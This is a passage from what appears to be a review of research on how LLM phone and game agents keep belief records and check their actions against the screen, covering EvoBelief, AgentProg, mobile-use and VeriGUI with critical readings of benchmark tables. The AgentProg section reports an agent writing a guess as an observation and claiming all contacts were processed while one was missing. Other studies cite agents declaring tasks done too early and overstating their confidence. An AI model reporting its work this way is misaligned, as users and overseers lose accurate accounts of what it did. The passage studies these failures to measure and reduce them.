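For the message to Dana, the situation record would hold that the agent tapped Send, that the inbox is open, and that delivery is unknown. The rule record might hold that if the phone is online and the agent taps Send, the message appears in the Sent folder. If the agent looks there and the message is missing, it updates the situation record to show that this message has not gone out. The missing message is a counterexample to the rule only if the agent had seen that the phone was online. Otherwise the test is inconclusive and the agent keeps the rule.

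A rule goes through these stages:

1. An outcome differs from the language model's prediction, or the agent lacks a fact that would change its next action. The system writes down one or more hypotheses.
2. Later events test them, or the agent runs an experiment for the purpose, with the criteria for success and failure fixed in advance.
3. Once a hypothesis has support from at least two tasks and two different sets of objects, it becomes a validated rule and may change the agent's predictions and plans. The event that suggested it doesn't count as support.
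4. After a counterexample, the system narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, it suspends the rule, and if repeated counterexamples leave none, it retires it.

Ordinary code enforces these stages, and the language model stays unchanged. In one ALFWorld task, an agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug from across the kitchen, saw that nothing happened, and ran out of steps without recovering. EvoBelief had already learned, from working with bread and then lettuce, that cooling works only at the open fridge. It walked to the fridge first and finished the task in ten steps.

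The next table compares EvoBelief with a version of the same agent that has no learned rules, and with WorldEvolver, an earlier system that stores past transitions and general facts. ScienceWorld is a text game about elementary science experiments. In the MiniGrid puzzles, the agent has to get through a locked door on a small grid. Halfway through each series of 40 puzzles, the key that works changes, and the agent isn't told.

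| Test and model | EvoBelief | Without learned rules | WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 42.5% | 35.1% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 76.1% | 44.8% | 61.9% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| MiniGrid, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 0.4% | 5.8% |

EvoBelief's advantage over an agent without learned rules is solid, but its advantage over WorldEvolver is less certain. Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with WorldEvolver eight times on the two text games, and in four of those comparisons every agent had a memory of earlier episodes. EvoBelief scored higher in all eight, but in five of them the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap on MiniGrid is huge partly because the researchers designed those puzzles around steps that a language model would not expect, such as closing the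 door again before lifting a box. In an easier version, the agent without rules solved about half the puzzles and EvoBelief solved about 80%.

In one MiniGrid series, the system withdrew its stale rule about the blue key after the rule failed in the first two puzzles following the switch. The agent succeeded again two puzzles later, and two puzzles after that an experiment validated a new rule about the green key. When Wang and colleagues disabled experiments, the success rate fell to 0.4%. Letting rules take effect after a single supporting case made almost no difference to the success rate (68.3% against 69.6%), probably because the same action in these puzzles always has the same effect. Software that sometimes fails at random would be a harder test of whether requiring repeated evidence is worthwhile.

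Hidden state can lead an agent using this method to drop a correct rule. In DiscoveryWorld, a simulated science laboratory, an early version of EvoBelief worked out which soil nutrients a plant needs, then dropped the rule because nothing grew in one patch of soil. That patch may have had no seed in it, but the agent could not see whether it did. On a phone, a lost connection could similarly lead an agent to drop a correct rule about the Send button.

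### What each record can be wrong about

| Record | What it stores | Who updates it | How it shows uncertainty | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | Claims about the present state | A trained language model | One of seven words for each claim | An observation that conflicts with the claim |
| Belief-State Engine | A probability for every possible state | A program, using Bayes' rule | Numbers that add up to one | An observation that is improbable in that state |
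| EvoBelief, situation | Objects, relations, quantities and progress | A language model or code, depending on the environment | A list of unknowns | A newer observation |
| EvoBelief, rules | What follows from an action under a condition | Code | The rule's status and the evidence for it | A different outcome although the condition held |

An agent can use a claim such as "the message is in the Sent folder" to work out where to look and what would prove the claim wrong. A probability of 0.75 doesn't provide that information, and a single observation can shift the probability but rarely refute it. However, if an observation has probability zero in every state on the engine's list, the engine records that its model of the environment may be wrong.

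### Can a model judge its own certainty?

Certainty labels are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that claims given a probability of 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. To check this, Singh and colleagues converted the labels to numbers, from 1 for "confirmed" down to 0 for "unknown", and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (lower is better). The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps, but an agent that gave every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25. By this measure the labels were never better than chance, although Singh and colleagues describe them as better than chance throughout.

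The conversion is partly to blame. The prompt defines "unknown" as having no evidence, not as a probability of zero, and 68% of the claims given that label early in a game were true. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones were true. An agent can rely on these top two labels, but it should check any claim labeled "unknown". If it treated "unknown" as "not sent", it would send Dana the message twice.

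Probability words can also be misread when one model writes them and another model or a person reads them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares language models with 20 studies of how people interpret such words, and finds that the models assign them higher probabilities than people do. A few models translated between words and numbers no more consistently than chance. Joint training may protect Agent-BRACE's policy from misreading its belief model, because the policy can learn what the belief model means by "probable", but a user who reads the list has no such training.

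Agents can be overconfident even when they state their confidence as a number. In the long tasks of *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents gave an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point, but 31% of the attempts succeeded. They were estimating success on the whole task, which may be harder to judge than a single fact. Training can help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent on ALFWorld for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did not become less successful at the tasks. It mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

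A model can also start with reasonable probabilities and update them badly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. Putting beliefs into words may itself make updates worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that in the early rounds of its games, models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did.

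*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the most recent study, tested models on games of twenty questions and on identifying invented proteins from noisy measurements. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities when the problem supplied the necessary figures, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also gave close approximations on problems that have no exact solution. A strong model may therefore not need a separate engine to do the arithmetic.

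### Exact numbers or wider coverage

The agent also needs a source for these probabilities. The protein puzzles and the Tiger problem both come with their probabilities, but no app publishes how often its Send button fails or how often it skips the confirmation. In the message example, changing the chance that a sent message shows no confirmation from 0.30 to 0.60 raises the belief that the message went out from 0.75 to 0.86. Either guess is defensible, and the calculation can't show which is right. *Belief-State Engine* allows for learning the probabilities from records of past use but doesn't test this in its experiments.

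The list of states is also a problem. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a phone give over a million combinations, and the basic form of the update involves every pair of combinations, about a trillion. Approximate methods can reduce this, for example by tracking unrelated facts separately. But someone still has to think of each fact beforehand, and an update cannot assign any probability to a state that is missing from the list. In free text, an agent can add "the app may have asked for a new password" when it becomes relevant.

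In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) hand-built a module that tracks where an object could be in a text game, and let agents query it. Agents that could ask which places were still possible did better than agents with only a record of what they had seen. When some places were much more likely than others, adding the probabilities helped agents finish sooner, but agents without them succeeded about as often within the step limit. If this carries over to software, a message record that lists "sent, waiting or still a draft" already gives the agent most of the benefit, and measured failure rates would mainly help it decide where to look first.

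All three systems have so far run only in simulated worlds, mostly text games, and never on a graphical interface. Wang and colleagues call real software agents a next step, but warn that experiments there could be costly or impossible to undo. Text games are also easier for the agent in two ways. First, they describe each scene accurately in words, whereas an agent that misreads a screenshot would record its mistake as "confirmed". Second, little changes in them unless the agent acts. Agent-BRACE labels a belief "almost certain" if the agent once saw evidence for it and has seen nothing since that contradicts it, so a payment account would keep that label long after the friend's phone number had passed to someone else.

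Researchers have used simpler records with real interfaces. Liu and colleagues use a fixed set of fields to describe each kind of hidden state in Android apps, such as the clipboard's contents. Tian and colleagues have a phone agent keep a plain list in which each entry is either an observation or a hypothesis.

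## How does a running agent test its beliefs against the screen?

A list of observations and hypotheses only helps if the agent removes entries that turn out to be false. It has to do this during the task, because one false entry can spoil every later step. Testing beliefs during the task is called runtime verification. Tian and colleagues' phone agent, AgentProg, does this with a component called the Global Belief State, which compares the agent's list with each new screenshot. The paper includes the full prompts and several of the lists, so readers can see both what the designers intended and what the component did.

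### The program that the agent follows

AgentProg first has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a plan as a program. The steps are written in ordinary English but organized with the loops, conditions and variables of a programming language. One task is to add three new contacts and send each of them a text message. The program stores the names and numbers in a variable, then uses a loop to add each contact and send the message.

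A pointer marks the current line. Gemini turns that line into a short piece of Python, such as a command to open an app or tap a button, and a second model, UI-TARS-1.5, finds the button on the screen. After the command runs, Gemini decides whether to keep the pointer on the same line, move it to the next one, or leave the loop or function.

The program also determines what stays in the model's input. When the agent has finished with the first contact, AgentProg drops most of the record of those taps and screens. It keeps the program, the pointer, the variables, a shortened command history, and the belief list. The input stays short even when a task has twenty repetitions, but the belief list becomes the main account of what has happened on the phone.

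### One turn of the cycle

Tian and colleagues call their cycle "Predict-Verify-Align". The agent keeps hypotheses about the phone and compares them with the screen. If the two conflict, it marks the affected hypotheses as invalid and turns from the task to recovery. No separate program makes the comparison. Gemini does it in the same response that contains the next action, in this order:

1. It describes everything on the screen, without commenting on whether this is what it expected.
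2. It goes through the old list. It corrects or deletes entries that the screen contradicts and keeps those that the screen confirms. It also keeps any entry that the screen cannot settle.
3. It judges whether anything has gone wrong, in this step or an earlier one.
4. It plans one simple action. If something has gone wrong, the plan has to deal with that first, and the plan overrides the current line of the program.
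5. It writes the command, or decides where the pointer goes.

Gemini goes through this routine twice per step, first to choose a command and then, after the command has run, to decide whether to move the pointer. The second pass checks the result of the action against a new screenshot. If the screenshot does not show that the agent has reached the goal of the line, Gemini should leave the pointer where it is, even if the command ran without an error.

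The ban on comments in the first step is sensible, since a model that begins with "the save worked" may interpret the rest of the screen to fit that claim. The prompt also includes a warning that earlier commands may have failed silently, and it ranks the screenshot above both the command history and the belief list as evidence.

The rule about entries that the screen can neither confirm nor contradict is more of a problem, because those entries never expire. Tian and colleagues justify the rule by correctly pointing out that the agent could not recover such an entry by looking again, but the entry can become false without the agent noticing. Suppose the agent notes that the clipboard holds a phone number, and something else then overwrites the number. An ordinary screenshot won't contradict the note, so the note stays on the list until the agent pastes the wrong text.

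### A lost form and a blocked path

The paper gives a hypothetical example of the cycle. AgentProg is filling in a contact form for John Doe, and its list records that the form is open and that the name and email fields are complete. Then a stray touch or a crash sends the phone back to its home screen. AgentProg compares the home screen with its list and finds the conflict. It marks the two fields as no longer filled, records that the form is lost, and plans to restart the app and enter everything again. An agent that assumed its last step had worked might instead try to tap a Save button that is no longer there.

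The home screen refutes the belief that the form is on display, but it doesn't show what the fields contain. A crash may have wiped them, but after a stray tap on the Home button, Android will often keep the app in the background with the form as it was. Under the rule in AgentProg's prompt, the agent should keep the entry about the fields until it has reopened the app and looked. Assuming the form was wiped does little harm here, since the agent would only retype some text and perhaps create a duplicate contact. But if the last tap on an order form may have gone through, an agent that assumes it failed could buy the goods twice.

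In a worked example in the prompt, the model handles a similar accident more carefully. When a dialog shows that the Contacts app keeps stopping, the model drops its belief that the phone is on the home page but keeps its hypotheses about the form it cannot see. It then keeps the pointer where it is and plans to restart the app.

The paper's other main case is BrowserMaze, a task in which the agent has to open a web page and reach the bottom-right corner of a maze. The program assumed an empty grid, so its plan was to go down as far as possible and then right. When the agent tried to go right, its position did not change. It recorded an obstacle, began to alternate between down and right, and reached the goal.

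The maze shows the cycle at its best because the agent expected its position to change, and the screen was bound to show whether it had. Tian and colleagues also report that only 2.5% of the programs written for the benchmark had errors that the agent could not recover from while running them. They do not show how the agent would have handled this maze without its belief list, and Gemini might have tried another direction anyway.

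The evidence is visible in both cases, but the paper justifies the component by citing hidden state, such as the clipboard's contents. AgentProg has a command that reads the clipboard directly, and its prompt allows the agent to explore to settle an important hypothesis, but neither worked case shows it doing so.

### The empty Contacts app

An appendix prints belief lists from the task with three contacts: Hana Ferreira, Sophie Martin and Olivia Alves. When the extract begins, the loop has reached Sophie, the second person, so Hana should already be in the phone's contacts. The phone is showing its home screen.

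In a single response, Gemini gave a command to open the Contacts app and wrote in its updated list that the agent was already in the app, which "currently shows no contacts". The command had not run yet, so Gemini could not have seen the app's screen and had recorded a guess as if it were an observation.

The command then ran, and Gemini received a new screenshot and this list. It returned the list unchanged and left the pointer in place. It never identified the empty Contacts app as odd, even though one person was supposedly done.

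This has two possible explanations, and the check missed something in both. If the app really was empty, the agent had failed to save Hana's contact and should have gone back to add it. If the app did show Hana, the entry was false and the comparison with the screen should have removed it. The appendix has no screenshots from which to tell which explanation is right.

One reason may be that no entry on the list mentioned Hana. An empty app contradicts "Hana's contact is saved", but the agent had not recorded that statement, and AgentProg had already dropped the steps in which the agent dealt with her. The agent could still have inferred from the program that it had saved her contact, because the loop was on the second of three people, but comparing the list with the screen entry by entry doesn't prompt that inference.

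The last list in the appendix has the same gap. It records that the agent added Sophie and Olivia and sent each a message, but it omits Hana and still ends by stating that all the contacts have been processed. Python had signalled that no names were left in the loop, which shows that the program had gone through all three names but not that the phone had stored them. One printed run can't show how often this happens, though the paper presents it as a representative example.

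### Recording a belief and testing it

An agent can record a belief just by writing it down and carrying it forward, but testing the belief requires a later observation that would probably look different if the belief were false. In the earlier example of the Save button, looking at the document's text again was an observation but didn't test the belief.

The entries in the printed lists differ a good deal by this standard.

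| Entry | What it rested on | Could the next screenshot test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is inside the Contacts app | A guess, written alongside the command to open the app | Yes |
| The app shows no contacts | A guess, written at the same moment | Yes |
| The current contact is Sophie Martin | A variable in the program | No, but the program settles it |
| The next step is to open the Contacts app | The plan | No, because it is an intention |
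| The agent has added Sophie and sent her a message | Steps that AgentProg has since dropped | No, the screen shows Olivia's conversation |
| The agent has sent Olivia a message | The conversation now on the screen | Yes |
| The agent has processed all the contacts | The end of the loop | No |

The next screenshot could refute only three of these seven. The others may still be useful as a memory. An agent that has dropped its history needs to know that it has dealt with Sophie, or it may send her a second message. But the list would help in this way even if the agent never compared it with anything.

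The comparison also isn't independent, because the same model writes the list and checks it. If it misreads a screenshot, it can record the mistake and then confirm it by misreading the next screenshot the same way. Some researchers instead train a model specifically to judge whether an action had its intended effect.

### What happens without the belief list

Tian and colleagues measured what the component contributes by running AgentProg without it on two sets of tasks. AndroidWorld is a standard benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps. It judges success by inspecting the device's internal state (*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2026), so an agent cannot pass just by leaving the right screen open. AW-Extend is the researchers' own set of 19 longer tasks, such as deleting 20 events from a calendar. They also removed two other parts of AgentProg, one at a time.

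| Version of AgentProg | AndroidWorld | AW-Extend |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.0% | 68.4% |
| Without the Global Belief State | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| Without the pruning of finished steps | 61.6% | 39.5% |
| Without variables declared in the program | 64.2% | 50.0% |

Without the belief state, the agent completed about 28 fewer of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The AW-Extend result is less certain because there are only 19 tasks, each worth more than five percentage points. A score of 68.4% is 13 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for a single run would be about 46% to 85%. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but 35.1% is presumably an average, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks.

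Thirteen of the 19 tasks consist of adding or deleting entries in a calendar, an expense tracker or a recipe collection, and more runs would not make them more varied.

So the component matters, at least on AndroidWorld, but it is much less clear that this is because it tests beliefs. Besides the comparison with the screenshot, its prompt covers a detailed description of the screen, a record of progress, a judgement and a plan for the next action. The paper describes the reduced version only as one without this module, so all of these may have been removed together.

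The pruning makes this worse because AgentProg deletes most of the history of finished steps. Without a belief list, an ordinary agent could still consult its history, but AgentProg may have no record of what it has done.

Deletion tasks, which make up nine of the 19 tasks in AW-Extend, are a good example. The planning prompt recommends writing a deletion as a single line, with no loop. The pointer then stays on that line while the agent deletes twenty expenses, and the program doesn't record which ones are gone. The agent can keep a count in Python, but the belief list is the natural place for it.

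The other rows of the table also suggest that memory matters a great deal. Pruning finished steps doesn't test any beliefs, yet removing it lowered the AW-Extend score by 28.9 points, compared with 33.3 for removing the belief state. The three losses on AW-Extend add up to 80.6 points, more than the complete system's score, so they must overlap. The 33.3 points therefore can't be credited to the belief state alone, much less to its checks.

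These tests also probably gave the agent few unexpected events to detect. *AndroidReality* (2026), a study of how phone agents cope with disturbances, observes that researchers mostly develop and evaluate these agents on clean, stable interfaces, and it lists AndroidWorld among the benchmarks that add no disturbances. An accidental return to the home screen, for example, is probably rare there. Most of the conflicts that AgentProg could find would come from its own failed taps and false assumptions.

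A better experiment would compare three versions of the agent: one with no list, one that keeps a list but can't revise it using the screenshot, and one that keeps a list and revises it. The difference in performance between the last two would show how much the testing helps. This is a guess, but a large part of the gain probably comes from having a list at all. Agent-BRACE is consistent with this, since it did nearly as well without rewards for accurate beliefs.

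### Removing one check at a time

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, came closer to isolating the checks. They studied mobile-use, a phone agent from the company Minitap, which divides the work among five language-model agents. It has three checks that bear on false beliefs:

- After typing, a program reads the text back from the field and compares it with the intended text.
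- A loop detector looks for repeated actions and for actions that leave the screen unchanged.
- Before the task ends, a model checks each requirement of the goal against fresh evidence from the device. An unsaved change counts as a requirement not met.

The complete system succeeded in 79.4% of attempts on 90 AndroidWorld tasks, each run twice. The researchers then removed one check at a time.

| Check removed | Change in success (points) | 95% confidence interval |
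|---|---|---|
| Comparison of typed text | −0.6 | −7.2 to +6.7 |
| Loop detector | +0.6 | −5.0 to +6.1 |
| Final check of the goal | −3.3 | −10.6 to +3.3 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The checks may still be useful, because the intervals are wide and one check may catch what another misses. In a simpler version with a single agent, all the mechanisms together added 11.7 points, but they included screenshots and a scratchpad, so that figure also doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Still, these results make it harder to believe that testing alone gave AgentProg its 24 points. However, mobile-use relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro for its decisions, and a stronger model may need less help from such checks.

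Favreau and colleagues also sorted the 105 failures of a plain single-agent version by cause. The agent wrongly believed it had entered text in nine cases, acted on an outdated view of the interface in two, and declared the task complete too early in five. A good test of beliefs might have prevented these 16 failures. Another ten came from losing track of finished steps, which calls for a better record, and 20 came from repeating an action that kept failing. The largest specific group, 31 failures, came from misreading the screen or missing the target, and a check that relies on the same visual perception could repeat the error. The labels are approximate because the two models used to assign them gave different labels in 36 cases, and one of the researchers had to decide between them.

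Detecting an error helps only if the agent then corrects it. The program that read typed text back made 387 checks and found 14 mismatches. The agent went on to enter matching text in only two of those cases.

### AndroidWorld a year later

Tian and colleagues presented 78.0% as the best result on AndroidWorld, although the company AGI had reported 97.4% for its agent AGI-0 two months earlier. Favreau and colleagues report that by 9 November 2026 the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each from a single run, compared with 80% for people. Their final system averaged 98.0% over three runs on fresh versions of the tasks and solved 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs.

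That final system separates recording from testing more clearly than AgentProg does. Its last check treats the agent's statements about its progress as claims and accepts only evidence from the device, such as screens and logs of executed actions. But the researchers introduced this check along with many other changes and did not measure its effect separately.

Newer models account for part of the rise. MobileRun, one of the five systems at 100%, used GPT-6 Astra to reach that score. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, reports that MobileRun solved 79.8% of 104 AndroidWorld tasks with the weaker Gemini Flash 3.0. AgentProg's results come from a 2025 model, so they are a poor guide to how much a belief list would help an agent built on a current model.

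AndroidWorld can no longer settle that question, because the best systems have almost no room left to improve on it. It was also never a direct measure of verification. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that a final success rate does not show how reliably the agent carried out the task. Lim and colleagues found that success from a clean start only partly predicts how well an agent recovers from an error.

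### The cost in time

Tian and colleagues compared how much time and text AgentProg and two other phone agents used. UI-TARS is a model trained to operate screens, and it receives at most the last five screenshots. Mobile-Agent-v3 has a planner that splits the task into parts for another model to carry out. The figures below are averages over AW-Extend tasks that all three agents solved.

| Agent | Time per task | Text generated per task | Success on all of AW-Extend |
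|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProg | 2,662 seconds | 179,700 tokens | 68.4% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 1,604 seconds | 22,100 tokens | 28.9% at best |
| UI-TARS | 312 seconds | 3,200 tokens | 36.8% |

AgentProg averaged about 44 minutes on tasks that UI-TARS finished in about five. The averages cover few tasks, since Mobile-Agent-v3 solved fewer than a third of the 19, and the agents run on different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the belief list adds by itself. Tian and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to the text that AgentProg generates, including a new copy of the list at every call. They argue that people who leave a long task running in the background care more about accuracy than speed. That seems fair for deleting twenty expenses overnight, but not for a task that somebody is waiting for.

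AgentProg's failed attempts took far longer than its successful ones. Successful attempts averaged 37.7 steps and all attempts averaged 129.6, which implies roughly 330 steps per failure. Tian and colleagues attribute the length to repeated trial and error. Such long failures are hard to reconcile with their claim that the belief state lets the agent immediately detect and recover from unexpected situations. In these runs, the agent either did not notice that it was stuck or noticed but could not recover.

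The slow pace also affects the checks. The token counts imply about 82 model calls per successful task, or one every 32 seconds if the calls are evenly spaced. The screen had time to change even during the much shorter delay in Xu's tests. If a countdown is running or a message arrives, AgentProg's list could be out of date by the time Gemini finishes checking it.

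## Can a model be trained to notice that its last action failed?

AgentProg uses a long prompt to get a general model to check its beliefs. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models, called VeriGUI, to make one particular check at every step, namely whether the last action did what the agent expected. They wanted to fix a common failure in which a phone agent doesn't notice that a tap had no effect and keeps tapping the same spot until it runs out of steps.

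### Each prediction becomes the next test

VeriGUI writes four things at each step, in this order:

1. its reasoning about the screen, starting with what the last action did;
2. a verdict on that action, either SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE;
3. the next action;
4. a prediction of what the screen will show afterwards.

VeriGUI includes each prediction in the input for the next step and tests it against the new screenshot, whereas an entry on AgentProg's list can go untested for a long time.

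The main example in the paper is a failed attempt to open an app. At the first step, the agent taps where it expects the icon to be and predicts that the app will open. The tap misses, and the screen doesn't change. At the second step, the agent compares its prediction with the screenshot and outputs the verdict NO_CHANGE. It then has to use a different reasoning format, in which it works out why the tap failed, restates the goal and finds the icon again, before tapping the corrected position. If the app opens, the third step begins with SUCCESS.

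The untrained model repeated the same attempt endlessly. After the first stage of training, it could notice the failure but sometimes misjudged it and repeated itself for a while. After the second stage, it succeeded on the first retry. In another of the paper's cases, a tap on "Add to Cart" missed the button, and a small correction, tapping 20 pixels higher, worked.

Zhang and colleagues apply the label NO_CHANGE to any mismatch between the screen and the prediction, even if the screen did change. The model receives only the current screenshot, with the earlier steps as text. It can't compare that screenshot with the previous one, so it has to infer that nothing changed from the absence of the predicted result.

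### How to make failures from recordings of success

The training data comes from AndroidControl, a collection of about 15,000 recorded tasks in Android apps. These recordings don't show when an action failed or how to recover. Training on live phones would produce real failures, but it is slow and needs a lot of equipment (one earlier project used up to 64 Android emulators in parallel).

Zhang and colleagues therefore constructed examples of failed actions. They paired the screenshot from before a recorded step with a false history in which the agent had just performed a different, wrong action. The screenshot shows no effect from that action, so the correct response is NO_CHANGE, a diagnosis, and the action recorded at that step.

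GPT-4o invented the wrong actions, in fixed proportions:

- the right kind of element but slightly wrong coordinates (30%);
- the wrong kind of action, such as a long press instead of a tap (25%);
- the wrong element (20%);
- waiting when the agent should have acted (15%);
- a tap on an empty part of the screen (10%).

In one training example, the agent has waited five seconds for a sleep track to start in a meditation app, but the app still shows the search page. The correct response is to type the track's name into the search bar.

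The first stage of training was ordinary imitation of correct responses, with 70% normal steps and 30% manufactured failures. The starting points were two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote six responses to each situation, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The score was

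R = R_action + 0.5 × R_effect + 0.5 × R_verification

R_action is 1 if the action matches the recording and −1 if it doesn't. R_effect measures how closely the prediction resembles one written by GPT-4o, and counts only when the action is right. R_verification depends on the verdict:

- +1 for a correct verdict;
- −0.5 for answering NO_CHANGE when the action had worked, which the paper calls a miss;
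- −2 for answering SUCCESS when the action had failed.

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it reports success. If the last action worked with probability p, the answer SUCCESS earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, and NO_CHANGE earns (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p. SUCCESS earns more only when p is above two thirds. With equal penalties the threshold would be one half, so this reward favours NO_CHANGE when the model is unsure. That is sensible for a tap on an icon, but wrongly answering NO_CHANGE carries the same penalty after a payment, when it could lead the agent to pay twice.

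The paper doesn't test equal penalties, so the contribution of the −2 is unknown. With R_action alone, the 3B model recovered from 44.9% of manufactured failures. Adding R_verification raised the recovery rate to 48.1%, and adding R_effect as well raised it to 51.1%.

### Recovery from planted failures

The main test uses failures made in the same way from recordings the model was not trained on. The agent sees the unchanged screen and the false history and gives one action, which counts as a recovery if it matches the recording. The table shows each model's recovery rate next to its accuracy on ordinary steps.

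| Model | Ordinary steps correct | Recovers from the failure | Repeats the failed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGUI-7B | 51.1% | 52.5% | 15.6% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 46.6% | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.7% | 45.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 42.2% | 37.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.1% | 21.9% | 11.0% |

GPT-5.1 had a very low recovery rate, yet it repeated the failed action less often than any other model. Its recovery rate was also nearly the same as its success rate on ordinary steps. It probably scored low because of poor aim, since it hit the right element in only 30% of ordinary steps that needed a position on the screen. The test also counts a sensible action as a failure if it differs from the one in the recording, which favours models trained on AndroidControl.

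So the comparison between models is little evidence of which ones notice failures. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts were right, which would have measured this directly.

Their comparison of different training for the same 3B model is much more informative.

| Training | Ordinary steps correct | Recovers from the failure | Repeats the failed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.2% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
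| Imitation of successful steps only | 42.6% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| Imitation with 30% failures | 41.7% | 45.5% | 26.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 46.6% | 51.1% | 24.3% |

Training the model to imitate successful steps made it better at ordinary steps but worse at recovering from failed ones. This is probably because the last action always worked in those examples, so they didn't train the model to check. Most GUI agents learn from similar recordings, and their developers would miss the decline in recovery if they measured only ordinary steps.

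Making 10% of the training examples failures wasn't enough to fix the problem, as the recovery rate was 30.3%. Raising the share to 50% gave a recovery rate of 45.4%, no better than at 30%, and accuracy on ordinary steps fell to 39.2%. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the test, which presents failures in exactly the same format as the training data.

### Live software and running cost

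Zhang and colleagues also ran VeriGUI on two benchmarks with live software, where nobody planted failures. MiniWoB++ consists of small tasks on web pages.

| Model | AndroidWorld | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGUI-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| UI-S1-7B | 22.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.9% | 47.0% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 12.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.1% | 21.2% |

VeriGUI-7B's lead over UI-S1-7B on AndroidWorld is about three of the 116 tasks, which could easily be chance. Its lead over its base model is larger, but some of that may come from practising ordinary steps in Android apps. The paper credits "a general habit of self-checking", but supporting that would require live results for the version trained without failures, which it doesn't report. These scores are also very low for AndroidWorld by late 2026 standards, as expected for models this small.

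The check makes each step's output about 45% longer and raises the time per step from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds for the 7B model. Over 50 recorded tasks, the agent made up some of that time by wasting fewer steps, so a whole attempt took 29% longer with the 7B model and 26% longer with the 3B model.

### Does a failed action leave the screen unchanged?

VeriGUI's training and its planted-failure test both assume that a failed action doesn't change the screen. Zhang and colleagues write that wrong actions "typically leave the screen unchanged". They also cite a figure from *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents' memory, that timeouts from repeated, ineffective actions cause 72.3% of failures. But a timeout shows only that an agent didn't finish within its limit. On a memory test, an agent might just as easily run out of steps because it forgot what it was doing.

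The manufactured failures cast doubt on the assumption because almost half involve the wrong element or the wrong kind of action. On a real phone, tapping the wrong button usually triggers that button's function.

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by 12 agents at OSWorld's desktop tasks, and human experts identified the action that caused each failure. Of 518 labels for the type of mistake, 68 (13%) were for actions that changed nothing. Another 105 were for poor aim, and some of those clicks presumably changed nothing either. Even if none of those clicks changed anything, two thirds of the labels would be for other mistakes, such as skipping a necessary step or working on the wrong file.

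This count probably understates how often actions have no effect. An agent that clicks on nothing, notices and clicks again may still finish the task, and its mistake is then left out of a collection of failed attempts. Phones may also differ from desktops. But the count does show that most of the mistakes that make a task fail are of other kinds, and those are harder to recover from. Agents went on to complete the task after 42.6% of ineffective actions, compared with 28.6% of skipped steps and 12.7% of actions on a wrong target.

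VeriGUI's two verdicts fit some of these situations poorly. The cases below are illustrations, and the verdicts follow from the paper's definition.

| What happened | What the next screenshot shows | Verdict by the definition | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tap missed the icon | The same screen | NO_CHANGE | Tap again, more accurately |
| The tap opened the neighbouring app | An unexpected app | NO_CHANGE | Go back, then tap again |
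| The app accepted two of three attachments | Most of what the agent predicted | Unclear | Add the missing one |
| The page is slow to load | The same screen, for now | NO_CHANGE | Wait, then look again |
| The server rejected the change, but the page shows "Saved" | What the agent predicted | SUCCESS | Check the saved record |

In the second case the agent can detect the error, but its training hasn't prepared it to recover. Every manufactured failure starts from the screen where the correct action is still available, so the model practises retrying but not getting back from a wrong page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation leaves out unintended navigation, partial changes and crashes.

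A finer set of labels would help. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a judge that classifies each step as completed, partial, failed or uncertain, and counts unwanted changes as failures. The judge also works out from the task what the step should have achieved, without relying on the agent's account. VeriGUI tests an action only against the agent's prediction, so if the agent chooses to open the wrong file and predicts that the file will open, the verdict is SUCCESS.

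### Practice on real mistakes

Bu and colleagues trained models on mistakes with real consequences. Their method, RoTS, lets agents attempt 20,000 tasks on live Ubuntu and Windows machines, and arranges the attempts at each task as a tree whose branches share their opening steps. It then expands the tree in two ways:

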